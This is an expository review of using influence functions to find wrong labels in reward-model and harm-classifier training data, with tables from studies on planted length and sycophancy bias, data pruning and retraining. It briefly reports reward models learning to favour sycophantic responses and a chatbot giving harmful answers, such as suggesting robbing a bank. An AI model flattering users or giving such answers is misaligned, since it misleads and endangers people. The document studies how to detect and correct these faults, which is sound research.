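Some evidence supports hiding the old label from reviewers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses. On four trials each, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some wrote reasons for preferring the rejected response. The experiment tested people's memory of their own choices, but it suggests that reviewers who see a recorded preference may find reasons to agree with it.

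One reviewer's disagreement is also weak evidence that a label is wrong. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset only 56.1% of the time. Several people should therefore judge each suspect comparison, with the option to call it a tie.

### Planted and real mistakes in a preference dataset

Min and colleagues tested influence estimates on the same Anthropic dataset by planting bias in the 15,000 comparisons that trained their Llama-3-8B reward models. To add length bias, they marked the longer response as the winner in a random fifth of the comparisons, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. To add sycophancy bias, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour responses that flattered or agreed with the user, as scored by two AI models. The validation sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response and 171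 in which they preferred the less sycophantic one.

The table compares influence with four other scores. The AUC is the chance that a reversed label ranks above an untouched one. The last two columns, calculated from the published error rates, show how many of the 15,000 labels people would have to read to find 80% of the reversed ones. In random order, they would have to read 12,000.

| Score | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Labels to read, length | Labels to read, sycophancy |
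|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 5,500 | 7,800 |
| Low model confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 | 9,700 | 10,600 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 10,100 | 10,900 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 10,900 | 11,500 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.582 | 0.533 | 10,600 | 11,600 |

Influence was clearly the best of the five, but reviewers would still have to reread more than a third of the dataset to find most of the planted errors. Reviewing only the top of the list, where errors are most concentrated, is more practical.

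Min and colleagues did this with the dataset's original labels. Four reviewers, including two of the paper's authors, checked the 100 labels with the most damaging estimated influence and 100 random ones. They judged the responses in shuffled order, without seeing the labels.

| Labels reviewed | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
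| Top 100, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100, sycophancy | 33 | 59 | 8 |

If each judgement cost $1, finding a wrong label in the length experiment would cost about $2.10 using influence estimates and $7.70 checking at random. The saving was smaller for sycophancy, where the costs would be $1.80 and $3.00. Human review was also worth paying for, because automatically reversing the top 100 labels in the length experiment would have corrected 47 labels but made 38 correct ones wrong.

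### What changed after retraining

In a separate test with the planted errors, Min and colleagues reversed the most damaging labels without human review and retrained the reward models. The table shows how often the models predicted people's choices. The "target" set guided the ranking, and the "opposite" set contains comparisons in which people preferred the longer or more sycophantic response. The last column is the average of the two, weighted by size.

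| Bias | Training labels | Target set | Opposite set | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | With planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Length | Top 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Length | No planted errors | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |
| Sycophancy | With planted errors | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Sycophancy | Top 6.26% reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Sycophancy | No planted errors | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

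Accuracy rose by 14 and 16 percentage points on the target sets, but these gains aren't independent evidence, because the same sets guided the choice of labels to reverse. In the length experiment, the reversals mainly made the model favour shorter responses. Accuracy on the opposite set fell by nearly 7 points, and even the model trained without planted errors did no better than chance overall. The sycophancy result is more encouraging, since combined accuracy rose by about 6 points, but it is based on only 321 comparisons.

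### Missing comparisons

The review of real labels compared influence only with random selection. Model confidence needs neither a validation set nor gradients, but nobody checked how many of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect were wrong. Its low AUC on planted errors doesn't show that it would do poorly on real ones, because the researchers planted one specific bias and computed influence with a validation set designed to expose it. Real labels also contain careless clicks and misread prompts, which low confidence may detect more easily.

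Min and colleagues compared influence with two AI judges on the planted errors. With the false-alarm rate matched to each judge's, influence found 5.3 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o and 25.6 points more than Gemini-1.5-Pro. For sycophancy errors, it found 14.8 and 11.9 points more, respectively. Both judges date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models. Their prompts also contained only three examples and an instruction to choose the more helpful and honest response. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help, but a current model with a written policy might do much better.

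A fairer test would give the same reviewers four shuffled lists of 100 labels, chosen by influence, by low confidence, by disagreement with a current AI judge, and at random. With three reviewers per label, the test would need at most 1,200 judgements. Until someone runs this test, a developer has good reason to try the AI judge first, because its labels are much cheaper.

### Correcting the labeller instead of the label

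Wrong labels often share a cause, so labellers might also learn what they are doing wrong from a list of suspect labels. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 comparisons, and a novice, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both judged responses by a weighted sum of the same four human ratings, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they used different weights. Alice's favoured correctness and penalised verbosity. At first they agreed on about 73% of the training comparisons.

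The researchers computed the influence of each of Bob's labels on the loss on Alice's set and treated the more damaging half as likely mistakes. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the two halves using the ratings, and used its weights as Bob's new weights. Agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2 points. The same procedure with Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance in place of influence lowered both.

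Bob's learning was simulated, and he adopted the new weights perfectly after an algorithm had processed all 8,218 of his labels. A real novice would probably look at a few dozen. Real labellers may also disagree about how correct a response is, which the simulation ruled out by giving Alice and Bob the same ratings. Still, the result shows that influence scores can contain information about a consistent difference in judgement, and a supervisor could use that information to write clearer instructions.

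### Ranking labels without a validation set

Self-influence is the influence of a training example on its own loss, gᵀH⁻¹g. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends it for choosing which labels people should recheck, because fitting a wrong label often distorts a model's predictions. For a harm classifier, self-influence equals (p − y)² × leverage, so it is high when the label contradicts the prediction and few other labels constrain that prediction.

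How accurately influence scores find wrong labels depends on the task. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that they identified over 90% of the mislabelled digits in MNIST, with under 1% false alarms. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still scored higher on average than correctly labelled ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped much more. Labels for harm or helpfulness are probably more like the X-ray labels.

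In *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026) used self-influence to choose which labels people should recheck. Their reward model gives each AI-generated video five scores, including one for how well it matches its text prompt. They computed self-influence separately for each score, because a label can be reliable for one and wrong for another. Reviewers rechecked the 1% of text-match labels with the highest self-influence. Of these, 84.8% carried the lowest rating, although many of the videos matched most of their prompts. One showed a knight riding through fog, as requested, and reviewers raised its rating from 1 to 4.

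The table shows the rank correlation between the retrained model's text-match scores and the test labels, multiplied by 100.

| Change to the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 50.61 |
| Remove examples with the highest loss | 50.76 |
| Remove examples with the highest self-influence | 51.58 |
| People correct the top 1% by self-influence | 51.62 |
| Give less weight to labels with high self-influence | 52.49 |

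Human correction helped, but no more than removing the examples automatically, and less than reducing their weight. The automatic methods also acted on all five scores, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a developer should try reweighting before paying reviewers. The reviewers may have helped most by showing that the original annotators applied the rating scale too strictly, which the developer can fix in the instructions.

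Wang and colleagues left out the Hessian, so their score is the squared length of the gradient. For a linear head trained with squared error, that is proportional to the squared error times the squared length of the features. Ranking by this score therefore resembles ranking by loss, which takes much less computation. Removing high-loss examples averaged 68.67 over the five scores, below the 69.57 for self-influence but above the 68.26 for no change. No reviewers checked a list ranked by loss, so it isn't clear whether they would have found fewer errors in it.

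### Removing suspect examples without review

Several studies delete examples with damaging estimated influence without having people review them first. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and computed each training pair's influence on 100 validation pairs. Removing the most damaging 10% of the training pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%. The test set had 1,000 pairs, so this gain is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

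Gradient similarity, which omits the Hessian, was about as good as random choice at finding damaging examples but better than influence estimates at finding helpful ones. This suggests that the Hessian matters more for finding bad labels than for finding good ones, although the evidence comes from one small dataset.

In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) filtered the training data for a video harm classifier much more strictly. The data came from SafeWatch, which AI systems had labelled with little human checking. They kept a video only if its average influence was beneficial for validation videos of the same class and not damaging for the validation set as a whole. This removed about 59% of the videos and left 48,337. The table shows results on 535 AI-generated test videos.

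| Training data | Average accuracy over classes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.9% | 73.6 |
| Random subset with the same size and class mix | 73.0% | 70.9 |
| Filtered by influence | 76.7% | 75.3 |

This is the most informative of the pruning results because the random subset shows that the gain didn't come from the smaller size or the different mix of classes. Two students also labelled 100 of the retained videos and agreed closely with the existing labels (kappas of 0.87 and 0.86). But Nahin and colleagues report no such check on the videos they removed, and they acknowledge that some had correct labels. A developer with a small budget could have people review a sample of the discarded videos to estimate how many correct labels the filter removed.

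### Starting from the model's failures

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*, replaced the validation set with examples of bad behaviour. They added 1,890 unsafe responses to 39,819 safe ones, trained a chatbot on the mixture, and collected 92 harmful answers from it. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on those answers and trained the model further to make responses like the top-ranked ones less likely. The process involved no human review.

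On new prompts, the method lowered an automatic harm score from 0.723 to 0.587. A model retrained after people had removed the unsafe data scored 0.630. On a second dataset, the method and manual removal scored almost the same. The paper also compares the method with further training on "human-corrected" answers, but those answers were based on GPT-4o's output, so the comparison isn't evidence against human correction.

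After a policy change or a run of user complaints, a developer can find labels to recheck by using the failed cases as the validation set and tracing them to the training labels behind them. But tracing one failure at a time can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that some harmful training examples looked beneficial when they measured influence on one harmful answer at a time. For example, training that makes a chatbot more likely to suggest robbing a bank can make it less likely to suggest selling drugs in reply to the same question. Grouping similar failures and computing influence on each group removed most of this problem.

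### When the validation set is wrong

A useful validation set can be small. In Min and colleagues' experiments, detection stopped improving at about 50 validation comparisons for length bias and 100 for sycophancy. The choice of comparisons mattered much more than their number. When they drew the validation set from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC for detecting length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620. That is about the same as the 0.616 for model confidence, a method that needs no validation set.

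With a validation set of comparisons in which people had preferred the longer response, the AUC fell to 0.202, meaning that the ranking mostly placed the planted errors below the correct labels. The calculation doesn't show which of the two validation sets is right.

Random mistakes in a validation set do less damage. If the model is unsure about the validation messages (p near 50%), a wrong label reverses that message's gradient. If 10% of the labels are wrong, their gradients cancel those of another 10%, leaving 80% of the original signal. The scores shrink, but their order stays roughly the same.

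Mistakes are more dangerous when reviewers share them with the people who labeled the validation set. Suppose the people who oversee a harm classifier wrongly believe that its policy forbids all questions about overdoses. They label nurses' questions as harmful in the validation set, so the correct "harmless" labels in the training set rise to the top of the list. Reviewers trained by the same people then change those labels to "harmful". Validation loss falls after retraining, which looks like success. At least some reviewers should therefore come from outside the team and work directly from the written policy, and the policy's owner should decide whenever reviewers want to reverse a group of labels together.

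The damage may not show up in accuracy either. Wu trained reward models on comparisons with a growing share of reversed labels, and reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly eliminated the gap, but most of it remained after reversing the 30% with the clearest winners. Reviewers are also most likely to disagree on close calls, so developers should be slow to change those labels. They should also track score gaps as well as accuracy.

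### When rare but correct labels look harmful

A correct label can rank as damaging because it is unusual. Suppose a training set contains 100 messages that look like flower orders. Ninety-five are genuine and labelled harmless, and five are coded drug sales, correctly labelled harmful. The classifier can't tell them apart, so it gives each message a 5% chance of being harmful. The validation set contains 20 genuine orders and no coded ones.

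Removing one of the five harmful labels would lower the validation loss by an estimated 0.2, whereas removing a harmless label would raise it by 0.01. The five harmful labels therefore take the top five places in the list of labels to recheck, even though they are correct. Ranking by self-influence also puts them first, with scores 361 times as high as the others. Deleting all five would reduce the validation loss from 1.03 to zero but leave the classifier with no evidence that such messages can be harmful. A reviewer who sees only the text might approve the deletion, because the messages look like flower orders.

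The video experiments show signs of this problem. Wang and colleagues warn that high self-influence doesn't separate wrong labels from difficult but useful ones. Removing the top 0.1% or 0.5% for each score improved their model, but removing 2% made it worse than removing none. In the SafeWatch data, however, the filter discarded 80% of violent videos, which made up 13% of the data, and 27% of videos of illegal activities, which made up 2%, so it didn't remove the rarest classes most often. These figures don't show what happened to unusual videos within each class.

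Reviewers need the context that the original labeller had, such as the sender's history or the report that led to the label. For severe harms, a specialist should confirm any change from "harmful" to "harmless". The developer can also add confirmed rare cases to the validation set. If that set included two coded drug sales among the 20 genuine orders, removing one of the five harmful labels would raise the validation loss by an estimated 0.18 instead of lowering it. All five would then drop from the top of the review list to the bottom.
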